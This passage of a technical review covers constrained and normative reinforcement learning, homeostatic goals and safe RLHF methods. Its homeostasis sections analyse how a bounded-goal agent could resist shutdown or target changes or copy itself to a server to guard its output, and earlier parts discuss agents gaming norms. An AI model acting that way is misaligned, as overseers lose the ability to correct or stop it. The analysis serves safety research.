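Hatschka and colleagues tested a similar set of norms with a supervisor that uses answer set programming, in which a solver finds the outcomes that break the fewest or least important rules. Pac-Man always had to avoid blue ghosts, had to avoid orange ghosts until he had eaten a ghost, and had to stop for one move after eating any ghost. Protecting blue ghosts had the highest priority. Over 1,000 games, he ate 2 blue ghosts and 43 orange ones, and still won 89.9 per cent of the games. *Normative Narrator* (Neufeld and van Berkel, 2026) also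 builds on a supervisor of this type and adds a module that explains the supervisor's guidance.

Exceptions also give a learning agent something to exploit. In one test, Neufeld and colleagues permitted Pac-Man to eat any ghost once he had broken the vegan rule. He broke it in 55 of 1,000 games and ate 97 ghosts. They suggest that the extra reward drew the agent into situations where it could not avoid a violation, but 55 is too close to the 43 ghosts eaten under the plain vegan rule to confirm this. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, uses the term "norm avoidance" for cases where learning agents game norms. The fence rules raise the same problem, since an owner who wants a fence could buy a cottage by the sea, and the rules do not specify whether that is compliance or evasion.

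### Searching for a policy that satisfies a formula

In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) keep the reward for the task and replace the cost limit with a logical formula. In their logic, an obligation is something an agent ought to bring about, and it can include probabilities. In one example, a robot must have a probability of at least 0.85 of avoiding a hazard until it reaches its goal.

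The algorithm starts from a policy that satisfies the formula. For each state, it lists the actions that seem to keep the probability high enough, and switches to the best of these if that increases reward. It stops when no switch helps. Makarova and Abbas state a theorem that the final policy satisfies the formula and that no permitted change in a single state would improve it.

The proof appears to have a gap, because the algorithm tests a new action using probabilities calculated for the old policy. Suppose a robot must reach a dock with a probability of at least 0.5, and it earns 10 points for every step it spends outside. It starts with a policy that goes straight to the dock. To test the action "stay", the algorithm uses the old policy's probability of reaching the dock from the state where staying would leave the robot. That probability is 1, so the action passes. Staying earns more,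 so the algorithm adopts it, and the robot never reaches the dock. Recalculating the probability from the starting state before accepting each change would prevent this.

The experiments used two models, with four and six states, and the algorithm had to be given all the transition probabilities. On the smaller model, it found the best permitted policy for both formulas. On the larger one, it stopped at 26.03 in one test, when the best possible value was 78.71. Adding random choices helped it avoid stopping short of the optimum, but for the hazard formula, even with the best setting, it found the optimum in only 42 of 100 runs.

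This method does not resolve the fence paradox. Makarova and Abbas set aside conflicts between norms, and the algorithm cannot start unless some policy satisfies the formula. The formula requires a probability of at least 0.85, which allows failure in up to 15 per cent of runs.

### Separating moral reasoning from the task

Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* that a single policy should not handle both the task and the norms, because nobody can then inspect or contest the moral part. GRACE divides an agent into three modules. A moral module uses explicit reasons to determine which types of action are permissible, a decision module chooses a specific action to pursue the task, and a guard blocks any action that is not of a permissible type. A person, committee or other moral advisor outside the agent corrects mistakes and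 gives reasons.

Their example is a hypothetical therapy assistant with a rule to protect private data. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The moral module treats the patient's location as private, so the assistant does nothing. The advisor objects that the assistant should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm, and the module adds a duty to report such risks that takes priority over privacy. This correction gives the module a reason it can apply to other patients, which a higher penalty would not.

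The patient then asks the assistant not to intervene. The moral module has no priority between preventing harm and respecting the patient's wishes, so it permits both intervening and not intervening, and leaves the choice to the decision module. Jahn and colleagues note that this module's choice might depend on the actual risk to the patient, but also on the effect on its own task. The separation between the modules is therefore weakest in unresolved moral conflicts, because the module that pursues the task makes the final choice.

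Jahn and colleagues propose GRACE as an architecture, support it with this worked example, and leave its reliability and its effect on task performance to later evaluation. They mention two proof-of-concept implementations, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models. Any guarantee would depend on the guard, which has to determine whether a specific action, such as dialling a number, belongs to a permissible type, such as reporting a risk. When an action's effects are uncertain, the result is a probability, and a designer must again decide how high it has to be.

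## Agents that keep several needs within a target range

The limits described so far apply on one side only. A car, for example, may impose any amount of risk below its limit. Many human needs have both a lower and an upper limit, since a room can be too cold or too hot and a patient can receive too little insulin or too much. Living things keep such quantities within a narrow range, a process biologists call homeostasis. Roland Pihlakas's essay *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* proposes giving AI systems goals of this kind, with a penalty on both sides of a target, instead of rewards that always grow as a quantity increases.

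The proposal suits needs but not harms, because an agent penalized for falling below a target level of harm would have to cause more of it. For example, a delivery robot with a target of 0.25 jostles per trip would have to jostle people deliberately on quiet days to avoid the penalty.

### Reward as a return towards the target

The formal version comes from neuroscience. Keramati and Gutkin, in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, wanted to explain how an animal's bodily needs determine what it finds rewarding. Let hᵢ be the current value of a bodily variable, such as temperature, and hᵢ* its target, or setpoint. (A PID controller has a setpoint too, but uses the deviation to adjust training, whereas here the deviation determines the agent's reward.) The total deviation, which they call the drive, is

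D = ( Σᵢ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ )^(1/m),

where n and m are free parameters. With both set to 2, D is the ordinary straight-line distance from the target. The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces D. A glass of water therefore rewards a thirsty animal and punishes one that has already drunk too much.

Keramati and Gutkin prove that a policy which maximises the discounted sum of these rewards also minimises the discounted sum of deviations. In separate time steps the algebra is short:

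Σ γᵗ (Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁) = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …).

The starting deviation D₀ is fixed, so the agent can raise its total reward only by lowering later deviations. This definition of reward works only with discounting (γ below 1), even though discounting looked odd as a way of counting collisions. Suppose a body starts at its target temperature, drifts 5 degrees away and comes back. The rewards are −5 and +5. Without discounting they add up to zero, the same as if the temperature had never moved. With γ = 0.9 they add up to −0.5.

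The theory also covers actions that an agent takes before a deviation occurs. Mansfield and Cunningham (1980) gave animals a cue and then injected them with ethanol, which lowers body temperature. The drop faded over eight days of injections, and when the cue came without ethanol on the ninth day, the animals' temperature rose above normal. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learned the same response because warming up early reduced the total deviation.

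### Two needs and a squared penalty

Pihlakas suggests penalising the deviation directly:

reward = −Σᵢ wᵢ (targetᵢ − actualᵢ)²,

where the weights wᵢ express how much each need matters. Suppose a care robot looks after someone who is 6 units short of water and 2 units short of food, with both weights at 1. The robot can bring one unit at a time.

| Next action | Water shortage | Food shortage | Penalty | Improvement |
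|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 2 | 36 + 4 = 40 | |
| Bring water | 5 | 2 | 25 + 4 = 29 | 11 |
| Bring food | 6 | 1 | 36 + 1 = 37 | 3 |

The robot brings water until both shortages are 2, and then alternates between the two needs. If the penalty were proportional to the shortage, either action would gain 1, so the penalty would not favour the worse need. A robot that earned a point for every unit delivered would keep bringing water after the person had had enough.

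The weights can change this order. If food has a weight of 4, bringing food improves the total by 12, so the agent does that first. Alternating may also be wasteful if the kitchen and the well are far apart. One of the open problems Pihlakas lists is how an agent should work out how long it may neglect one need while it attends to another.

If the robot also earned points for each extra unit of water, it would settle somewhat above the target, as it did under the quadratic penalty on bridge crossings. Pihlakas proposes diminishing returns for open-ended goals, such as earning money, so that they cannot outweigh everything else. He acknowledges that some rules, such as a ban on killing, may need strict priority.

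### Why bounded goals might be safer

Pihlakas's target is the "paperclip maximiser", an imagined AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips because one more is always better. An agent that has to make 100 paperclips can stop at 100. If it has several such goals, pushing one to an extreme usually pulls the others out of range, and this limits how much it can gain from any single extreme action. (The pseudonymous writer faul_sname doubts the premise that more capable agents should come to resemble single-minded maximisers at all. If that doubt is right, the proposal solves a less urgent problem.)

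He also expects such an agent to accept interruption more easily. If its target is 100 paperclips and 100 are already in the bin, it loses nothing by being shut down as long as they stay there, whereas a maximiser loses all the paperclips it would have gone on to make.

This works for finished tasks but not for needs that require constant attention. If a variable drifts one unit further from its target at each step after the agent is switched off, the squared penalties add up to 338,350 after 100 steps. A maximiser that makes one paperclip per step would have lost 100 paperclips in that time. The units are arbitrary, but the total penalty grows roughly with the cube of time, while the maximiser's loss grows linearly. A homeostatic reward is never above zero and has no lower limit, so an agent that counts what happens after shutdown could have more reason to resist it than a maximiser would.

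Changing the target raises a similar difficulty. If people lower it from 100 paperclips to 50, a future with 50 paperclips still has a penalty of 2,500 under the old target, so the formula alone gives the agent a reason to prevent the change. Pihlakas answers that the agent should assume from the start that people may change its targets, and that one of its goals should be to remain agreeable to its operators. These requirements are sensible, but a designer has to add them to the squared penalty. Pihlakas acknowledges that the details still need to be worked out and tested.

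### What trained agents did

*From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2025) presents a set of small environments for testing these ideas. An agent moves around a grid of 5 by 5 open cells that may contain food, water, coins or dangers. In the homeostatic environments, its score falls when its food or water level is too low or too high. Other environments have food that grows back more slowly when little is left, or a single food tile that two agents must share.

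Pihlakas trained three standard algorithms (DQN, PPO and A2C), each with three network designs, for about a million steps, and repeated the training 100 times. He compared them with random movement, a program of handwritten rules, and the language model GPT-4o mini, which he ran once per environment. The table gives average scores on layouts the agents had not seen in training, using the best of the nine trained designs in each row.

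| Environment | Random | Best trained | GPT-4o mini | Handwritten rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, more is always better | 0.85 | 19.88 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Food with dangerous tiles | −1.15 | 19.81 | 19.85 | 19.89 |
| Food within a range | −90.75 | −90.68 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Food and water within a range | −181.76 | −182.10 | −185.50 | 16.12 |
| Food and water, plus gold | −177.25 | −174.82 | −169.05 | 16.73 |
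| Food that grows back | 9.04 | 4.67 | 1.05 | 0.64 |
| Shared food | −87.45 | −81.79 | 11.35 | 41.50 |

The best of the trained agents collected food almost perfectly when more was always better, but did about as badly as random movement when they had to keep it within a range. Handwritten rules could do this, so the task was possible. The rules did worst of all on food that grows back because they did not account for sustainability, while the random agent took so long to find the food that the food had time to spread.

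The useful evidence comes from DQN, since PPO and A2C did poorly on new layouts even in the simple food task. When training and testing used the same layout, DQN's best score for keeping food within a range rose only to −72.91. Overeating lowers the score just as hunger does, so greed did not help these agents, and one that scores −91 is failing at its own goal. The results suggest that standard algorithms have trouble learning a two-sided goal, which is a practical problem for the proposal. They provide little evidence about whether an agent that did learn one would be safe.

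### Language models that drifted after a good start

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, removed the grid and gave two small language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, the same kinds of problem in text. At each step the model read the current levels, its separate rewards and penalties and the full history, and replied with one or two whole numbers. Each model did ten runs of 100 steps on each of four tasks:

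- keep one variable near its target despite random changes;
- keep two independent variables near their targets of 100;
- divide up to 10 units per step between two growing totals, each with diminishing returns and a penalty for imbalance;
- harvest a renewable resource without running it down.

Both models mostly succeeded with one variable. With two, they often behaved sensibly for a while and then let one variable run away. Pihlakas and Kuriakose publish annotated examples and the raw logs, but no failure rates. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta explain in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that averages would hide the pattern, because failures begin at different steps and affect different variables. That is a good reason to print the examples, but Pihlakas and Kuriakose could also have counted the failed runs. Without that count, a reader can't tell how common the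 worst cases are.

| Model and task | When the drift began | Position after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, two variables | Step 42 | One variable 227 above target |
| GPT-4o mini, two variables | Step 8 | One variable 10,978 above target |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, two totals | Step 8 | Totals of 1,076 and 154 |
| GPT-4o mini, two totals, with a hint to balance them | Step 2 | Totals of 125 and 1,105 |

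The models had enough information to detect the mistake. At step 99 of the second run, GPT-4o mini added 325 units and received a consumption reward of 325 and a penalty of more than 100,000. In the third run, Claude 3.5 Haiku received a reward of about 0.94 for its last harvest and a penalty of 460 for the imbalance. The hint improved performance on this task but did not eliminate the failures.

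Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer several explanations, including a default towards maximisation and training that adds up different rewards linearly. The logs best fit their explanation that the models continued the pattern of their own recent replies. GPT-4o mini's runaway additions rose through 15, 20, 25, 30 and 35, then kept climbing with brief interruptions. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly began by shifting its effort towards the smaller total, but kept shifting in the same direction after the two were almost level at step 7. On the harvesting task, GPT-4o mini fell into repeating 2, 3, 4 with the stock at its maximum of 20, although it could have taken 5 at every step indefinitely, and a maximiser would have taken the extra food. A later abstract of *BioBlue* also favours this hypothesis, but leaves open why the runaway failures appear only with several objectives.

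Lack of memory probably wasn't the cause, because the history was far from filling the models' context windows. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a review of long-running agents, describes a similar result from Vending-Bench, in which models run a simulated vending-machine business. Every model had some runs that collapsed, and the collapses had no clear link to when the model's context filled up.

Both models in *BioBlue* are now old, and newer methods do better on at least one related task. In *Theory of Scene* (2026), language-model agents using a new coordination method shared a simulated fishery for 120 rounds and kept the stock at capacity until the game was nearly over. Then they fished it out, which was the best move for a harvest-maximiser that knew when the game would end. They had preserved the fish only for later catches. A target range for the stock itself would have penalised that last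 harvest, so the case gives Pihlakas's proposal some support.

### Making sure, and then making surer

An agent can reach a bounded goal and still work without limit to make sure of it. Suppose the agent with 100 paperclips estimates a 1 per cent chance that someone will steal them all. The expected penalty is 0.01 × 100² = 100. A lock that makes theft ten times less likely cuts the penalty by 90, a guard who does the same again cuts it by 9, and a fortress cuts it by 0.9. The reductions never reach zero, so if further precautions add no penalty of their own, the agent never stops taking them.

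A commenter on Pihlakas's essay extends this objection to lazy agents. If every action were slightly unpleasant for the agent, it wouldn't bother to build a fortress itself, but it could still rent a server, copy its own code without the laziness, and leave the copy to build one. Giving the agent other goals may not help either, since it can pursue them while the copy works.

Pihlakas replies that homeostasis is necessary for a safe agent but was never meant to be sufficient. He also denies that the main agent can create the copy without drawbacks, because it remains responsible for what the copy does, and a fortress uses resources and may disturb other things that the agent has to keep in range. He adds that whoever ordered the paperclips probably wants to take them away, so an agent that guards them forever has misunderstood the task.

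The strongest of these points is that precautions set back the agent's other goals. If each tenfold reduction in risk sets those goals back by 5, the agent gets the lock and the guard but doesn't build the fortress. This works only if the other goals include everything that an extreme precaution might damage. If no variable measures the land under the fortress, using that land doesn't count against the plan. Likewise, responsibility for the copy restrains the agent only if a designer has written it into the goals. Another commenter thinks the design is a great fit for agents of roughly human ability that cannot make large numbers of copies of themselves, which seems a fair estimate of where it would work.

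Pihlakas also applies his principle to precautions. He warns that an AI with an unlimited safety goal might use the universe's resources to check that it had never caused harm, and he wants such checks to have diminishing returns. A designer could go further and have the agent count any risk below 1 per cent as zero. Once the lock had brought the risk below that level, the agent would gain nothing from the guard, but it might still put endless effort into estimating the risk.

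### Whose range

The range for body temperature is based on what the body needs to survive, but there is no comparable basis for the ranges for privacy, novelty or time spent with other people. Having several bounded goals does not determine where each range should lie, and people may want different ranges. Suppose two people share a room, and one wants it at 19 degrees and the other at 23, each with a tolerance of one degree. The sum of their squared deviations from these temperatures is lowest at 21 degrees, where neither is comfortable. Setting the room to one person's preferred temperature doubles the sum from 8 to 16 but satisfies that person, and the two could take turns.

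The result also depends on how the designer groups the measurements. If 100 people each fall 1 unit short of what they need, the squared penalties add up to 100, the same as for one person who falls 10 units short. If the designer measures the group's total shortage instead, the penalty is 100² = 10,000. Pihlakas recognises this problem and suggests measuring at several levels, from individuals to whole communities, but the designer must then choose a weight for each level.

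An agent with a correct target can still miss it if it misjudges how its actions affect the variable. Keramati and Gutkin propose that animals use taste to estimate how well a food will meet their needs, and use this to explain why people overeat when food rich in salt, sugar or fat is freely available. An AI system that relied on a similar shortcut, such as a user's immediate approval, could push the variable above its target range while estimating that it was still within range.

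Pihlakas expects people to correct bad targets as they discover them, and the agent to then pursue the new ones. That safeguard depends on the agent accepting the change, but the squared penalty by itself gives it a reason to resist.

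## A language model trained with harm as a limited cost

The language models in *BioBlue* received their targets as text in a prompt. A developer can instead build a limit into training, as in the robot experiments, with harmful responses as the cost. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) did this in *Safe RLHF* by adding a cost and a Lagrange multiplier to the standard method for making chatbots helpful. They believe they were the first to combine that method with safe reinforcement learning, and several later methods build on theirs.

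### Separate labels for helpfulness and harm

A language model is a policy whose actions are tokens (words or parts of words). In this work an episode is one prompt and one response. Nothing in the environment scores the response, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) learns a score from people. Workers compare two responses to the same prompt, and a neural network called the reward model learns to give each response a number R that predicts their choices. The model assumes that a worker prefers response A to response B with probability

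σ(R_A − R_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred, and a response with a reward 2 points higher than the other's has an 88 per cent chance of being preferred. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write responses with high reward. A penalty on the KL divergence from the starting model discourages it from writing odd text that happens to score well.

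An ordinary preference comparison combines helpfulness and harm in one judgment. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a sister dataset to Safe RLHF, gives the example of a user who asks how to make methamphetamine. A complete recipe would be very helpful and extremely harmful. A worker who has to choose the better response must decide how much helpfulness makes up for the harm, and the reward model learns that trade-off.

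Both projects therefore had workers label the data in two stages. The workers first checked each question-answer pair against 14 categories of harm: hate speech, discrimination, violence, financial and property crime, privacy violations, drugs and weapons, non-violent unethical behaviour, sexual content, controversial topics and politics, misinformation about ethics, law and safety, terrorism and organised crime, self-harm, animal abuse, and child abuse. They labelled a pair safe only if it posed no risk in any category. Because they judged the question and answer together, a dangerous question with a responsible answer could still count as safe. They then ranked the responses to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

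The larger BeaverTails release has 333,963 safety-labelled pairs and 361,903 comparisons each for helpfulness and harmlessness. Workers agreed 82 per cent of the time on whether a pair was safe, but only 61 per cent of the time on which response was less harmful. Dai and colleagues found that workers agreed more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately (69 and 67 per cent) than when they gave a single overall preference (62 per cent).

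A single cost covers all 14 categories of harm. A response that takes sides in a political dispute and one that assists child abuse can both be labeled "harmful", although the rankings may distinguish between them. Being much stricter about one than the other would require a separate limit for each.

### What a cost of zero means

Dai and colleagues trained a reward model on the helpfulness comparisons and a cost model on the harmlessness comparisons. A limit on cost needs a number that marks where harm begins, and comparisons alone can't provide one. Only differences between scores affect the predictions, so adding 100 to every cost would leave them unchanged.

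The safety labels supply that point. For a pair in which workers judged response A more harmful than response B, training lowers

−ln σ(C_A − C_B) − ln σ(s_A C_A) − ln σ(s_B C_B),

where s is +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a harmless one. The first term pushes A's cost above B's. The other two push harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below it, as if workers had compared each response with an imaginary one exactly on the border. If only these two terms mattered, σ(C) would be the estimated probability that a worker calls the response harmful: 27 per cent at a cost of −1, 50 per cent at 0 and 99.97 per cent at 8.

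On test data, the cost models from the three rounds of training gave 85 to 96 per cent of responses a cost with the correct sign and ordered about three-quarters of response pairs correctly.

### From every response to the average response

Dai and colleagues first write down a strict requirement: maximise the average reward, subject to

C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and every response y that the model writes.

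This would be an almost-sure guarantee, at least for harm as the cost model measures it. They then observe that it is hard to achieve with reinforcement learning, and replace it with a limit on the average:

E[ C(x, y) ] ≤ d.

They set d to 0 in the first round of training and to −3 in the other two.

The reasons for the change are practical. A standard language model gives every possible response at least a tiny probability, so it cannot meet the strict requirement exactly. Training also sees only a sample of responses, which is enough to estimate an average but not to check every case. With an average, the usual multiplier works. Dai and colleagues keep a running average of recent costs and update

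ln λ ← ln λ + αλ(average cost − d),

so λ rises and falls but always stays above zero. Like Stooke and colleagues, they divide the objective by 1 + λ.

For the robots, costs could not be negative, so a limit of zero on average cost was as strict as a limit of zero on every episode. For the language model, a harmless response has a negative cost, so the average can stay within the limit even when some responses are harmful.

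### Three rounds on Alpaca-7B

The experiments started from Alpaca-7B, a model that follows instructions but has had little safety training. In each round, Dai and colleagues generated responses, had workers label them, trained new reward and cost models, and then trained the language model. Before the second and third rounds, researchers also attacked the latest model to find prompts that still produced harmful responses. When asked about the ideal murder weapon, for example, the first-round model declined to answer but then suggested a small concealed knife, while the third-round model declined without suggesting a weapon.

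On the evaluation prompts, workers judged 53.08 per cent of Alpaca-7B's responses harmful, compared with 2.45 per cent for the third-round model. Human judges also compared the models in pairs, which gave each model an Elo score, the kind of rating used in chess. From Alpaca-7B to the third-round model, the score rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, the third-round model would win about 89 per cent of comparisons with Alpaca-7B on helpfulness and 80 per cent on harmlessness.

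These gains are large, but they cannot all be attributed to the limit, because each round also added new labels and the later rounds added new attack prompts. A comparison with fixed weights isolates the limit's effect better. Dai and colleagues trained models on R − νC with seven values of ν from 0.01 to 100. Values of 0.5 and below sacrificed harmlessness, and values of 5 and above sacrificed helpfulness. Values of 1 and 2 improved both, but less than the multiplier did. Testing seven weights is fairer than testing a single fixed penalty, as the EthicAR study did, but the judge was GPT-4 and the comparison covered only the first round.

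### Ninety harmless responses and ten harmful ones

Suppose a model writes 90 harmless responses at a cost of −1 each and 10 harmful ones at a cost of 8 each. The average is

(90 × (−1) + 10 × 8) / 100 = −0.1.

The model meets a limit of zero on its average harm score even though 10 per cent of its responses are harmful. The multiplier then falls, and training concentrates on helpfulness. If the scores of harmless responses fell to −2, perhaps because the model added unnecessary warnings, 20 per cent of its responses could be harmful and the average would still be exactly zero.

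The limit does not restrict how often harmful responses occur, because very low costs on other responses can offset them unless every response is harmful. Whether a model meets the limit also depends on the training prompts. A model that averages +2 on dangerous questions would meet a limit of zero if half its prompts were about cooking and its answers to those averaged −2. A limit of −3 rules out the 100 responses above, but it would allow 90 responses at −5 and 10 at 8, which average −3.7.

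In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" and show that it happens in practice. They scored responses from Dai and colleagues' first-round model with the cost model used to train it. The average cost was −12.50, far below the limit of zero, but about 9 per cent of the responses had a positive cost. They also ran Safe RLHF on prompts where Alpaca-7B's average cost was already below zero but nearly half its responses were harmful. Training did not make the model safer.

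### Counting only the excess

Peng and colleagues replace C with max(C, 0), so a harmless response counts as zero however harmless it is. The 90 harmless responses in the example then contribute nothing, the 10 harmful ones contribute 8 each, and the average is 0.8. The average is zero only if no response is harmful. Peng and colleagues prove that this version is equivalent to the strict requirement that Dai and colleagues set aside.

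Their algorithm, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), sorts each batch of responses by the sign of the cost. It trains on the harmless ones for helpfulness alone. On the harmful ones, it weighs reward against cost, with a weight that grows by a multiple of the average excess:

λ ← min( λ + α · average of max(C, 0), λ_max ).

The weight never falls, because harmless responses no longer offset harmful ones. Capping it at λ_max (15 for Alpaca-7B) keeps training manageable, but the equivalence no longer holds, because a large enough reward can then outweigh some harm. The theorem also applies only to the optimization problem, so it does not guarantee that the training algorithm finds a policy free of harmful responses.

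| Starting model | Method | Average cost | Safe, by the cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% | |
| | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% | −0.71 |
| | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% | +1.01 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | None | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% | |
| | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% | −1.20 |
| | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% | +0.16 |

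On Alpaca-7B, the two methods' average costs differ by little more than 1, but RePO has fewer than half as many responses with a cost above zero. RePO also earned more reward, so it did not become safer by refusing more often and being less helpful. The cost model's scores overstate the safety of both methods because the model also guided their training. GPT-4 also rated RePO much safer, though it still rated more than a quarter of RePO's responses unsafe. It judged mostly different prompts, which may explain part of the gap between the two safety columns.

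Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the trained model's whole distribution of costs with the starting model's. Ideally, the trained model would be no more likely than the starting model to exceed any given cost level. They report that their method produces more harmless responses than Safe RLHF, with competitive helpfulness.

Chittepu and colleagues train on a looser condition than this ideal. It compares the two models' costs in order from lowest to highest and requires the improvements to add up to a set amount, but it ignores any places where the trained model is worse. If the 90 harmless responses went from −1 to −3 and the 10 harmful ones from 8 to 12, the total would be 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and the increase from 8 to 12 would not reduce it. Chittepu and colleagues also offer a version that gives more weight to the highest-cost responses. With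 nearly all the weight on the worst tenth, the total for the same change would be close to zero.

### A fixed penalty on the average

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, keep the limit on average cost but drop the multiplier. They subtract a fixed penalty,

λ · max( E[C] − d, 0 ),

which applies only while the average is over the limit. RePO takes the excess of each response and then averages, whereas this penalty averages first, so harmless responses can still offset harmful ones.

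A fixed λ works because the penalty has a sharp corner at the limit. The bridge robot would maximise p − λ max(p − 0.25, 0), where p is the share of trips on which it crosses at once. If λ is above 1, raising p increases this total up to p = 0.25 and reduces it beyond that, so the robot settles at exactly 25 per cent. It could not do so with a fixed weight on the whole cost or with a quadratic penalty.

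Pandit and colleagues prove that the best policy under their penalty exceeds the limit by at most ε if

λ ≥ R_max / ε,

where R_max is the largest possible reward. For the bridge robot, whose reward is at most 1, guaranteeing an excess of at most 0.1 would take a λ of 10, although anything above 1 is enough. The proof assumes without saying so that average reward is never negative. If rewards can go down to −R_max, the required λ doubles. In practice, Pandit and colleagues choose λ by experiment and do not use R_max. At λ = 30, every response in their test scored as safe, but many became much less helpful.

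They state that the limit holds in expectation and not for each response, so they certify only an average. Their cost model reduces how much harmless responses can offset harmful ones, because its scores run from 0 to 1. But with a limit of 0.5, their border between safe and unsafe, half the responses could score 0.1 and the other half 0.9, and the model would still meet the limit.

That cost model learns only from safe and unsafe labels. Pandit and colleagues argue that also training on comparisons distorts Safe RLHF's cost model. Five responses to a prompt have five labels but ten comparisons, so a harmless response repeatedly ranked below even safer ones may end up with a cost above zero. Their worked example shows this only because it fixes the safest response's cost at −0.9. If training could lower that cost too, it could satisfy both the labels and the comparisons.

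They also report a test in which Safe RLHF's cost model flagged 422 of 466 safe responses as harmful. Its overall accuracy was 58 per cent, far below the 85 to 96 per cent that Dai and colleagues reported, so the two tests probably differed in some important way. A cost model this strict would make a language model overcautious, and errors of any kind become more serious once training exploits them.

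To separate the effects of the cost model and the penalty, Pandit and colleagues trained four models and had people judge the responses:

| Cost model | Training method | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| New | Multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| New | Fixed penalty | 93.6% | 90.3% |

The new cost model alone helped more than the new penalty alone, and using both helped far more than the sum of their separate effects. The prompts came from the same collection as the new cost model's training examples, which probably favours it. The advantage was smaller in direct comparisons on 1,172 prompts, where the new method's win rate against Safe RLHF was 59 per cent for harmlessness and 54 per cent for helpfulness.

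Pandit and colleagues do treat responses individually in one add-on. The model writes ten responses to a prompt, and a program picks the one with the highest reward after subtracting a penalty for that response's own excess cost. A human expert judged 76 of 80 responses chosen this way to be safe, compared with 49 of 80 when Safe RLHF's model wrote the candidates. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) goes further. It leaves the language model's weights unchanged and makes the whole trade-off between reward and cost while the model writes.

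### Convergence of the final model

The usual convergence proofs for multiplier methods do not cover the final model, the one a developer releases. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a tiny version of RLHF that closely resembles the crowded bridge. A model chooses between two responses. One earns a reward of 1 but may be chosen at most 30 per cent of the time, which is how often the starting model already chooses it.

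The KL penalty changes the problem in one respect. For any fixed weight λ on cost, there is now a single best policy, which multiplies each response's starting probability by

exp( (R − λC) / β )

and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here β is the strength of the KL penalty, 0.05 in the example. A weight of exactly 1 gives the intended 30 per cent, so a fixed weight can solve this problem, as it could not for the bridge robot. But a weight of 0.9 gives 76 per cent and a weight of 1.1 gives 5 per cent. Such sensitivity may be one reason why none of Dai and colleagues' seven weights matched the multiplier.

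Finding the weight automatically is also difficult. With ordinary updates, the policy and the multiplier in this example kept oscillating and never settled. Li and colleagues instead use an "optimistic" update, which anticipates the next change. In their language-model experiment, it replaces the latest excess g_t with

2g_t − g_{t−1} = g_t + (g_t − g_{t−1}).

Added up over many rounds, the extra term g_t − g_{t−1} leaves just the latest excess. The update is therefore proportional–integral control with equal gains. For the excesses of 20, 10, 0 and −10 in the earlier PID example, it gives the same weights of 0.4, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. (In the experiment, Li and colleagues apply it to the logarithm of λ.)

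If training could set the probability of every response directly, the final policy and multiplier would provably approach the best solution, with a bound on the remaining distance that shrinks by a constant factor each round. The proof assumes that rewards are bounded and that some policy meets the limit with a margin. For a neural network, the final model is guaranteed only to come within some distance of the best solution, which depends on the error in each update and on the smallest probability the model gives any response. That probability is tiny for a response hundreds of tokens long, so the guaranteed distance may be too large to be useful.

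Li and colleagues tested the method on Alpaca-7B with Dai and colleagues' reward and cost models, and deliberately chose step sizes large enough to make ordinary multiplier training unstable. The model trained with their method ended within the limit with competitive reward, while the one trained with the ordinary method was less safe. This supports the claim about stability but does not show how much the method would help at the smaller step sizes a careful developer would choose. Both the proof and the experiment limit average cost, so a model that converged perfectly could still write the 10 harmful responses in 100.

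## A language model released only if it passes a statistical safety test

Safe RLHF produces a model whose average cost was close to the limit on the training prompts, but it doesn't measure how likely the model is to break the limit on new ones. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, added a test on prompts held out from training. Their method, HC-RLHF, returns the model only if it passes. The test gives a high-confidence guarantee that a returned model's average cost is within the limit, but individual responses can still exceed it.

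### The Seldonian framework

The guarantee follows a framework that Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, proposed in 2019. They called it Seldonian after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. Designers usually put limits on the model. Thomas and colleagues put them on the procedure that produces the model. Let D be the data, a(D) the model that the procedure returns, and g the amount by which a model exceeds its limit. The procedure must satisfy

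Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The probability comes only from the random sampling of the data, because a particular model either meets the limit or breaks it. If a developer collected many data sets from the same source and ran the whole procedure on each with δ = 0.05, at most about 5 per cent of the runs would return a model that breaks the limit.

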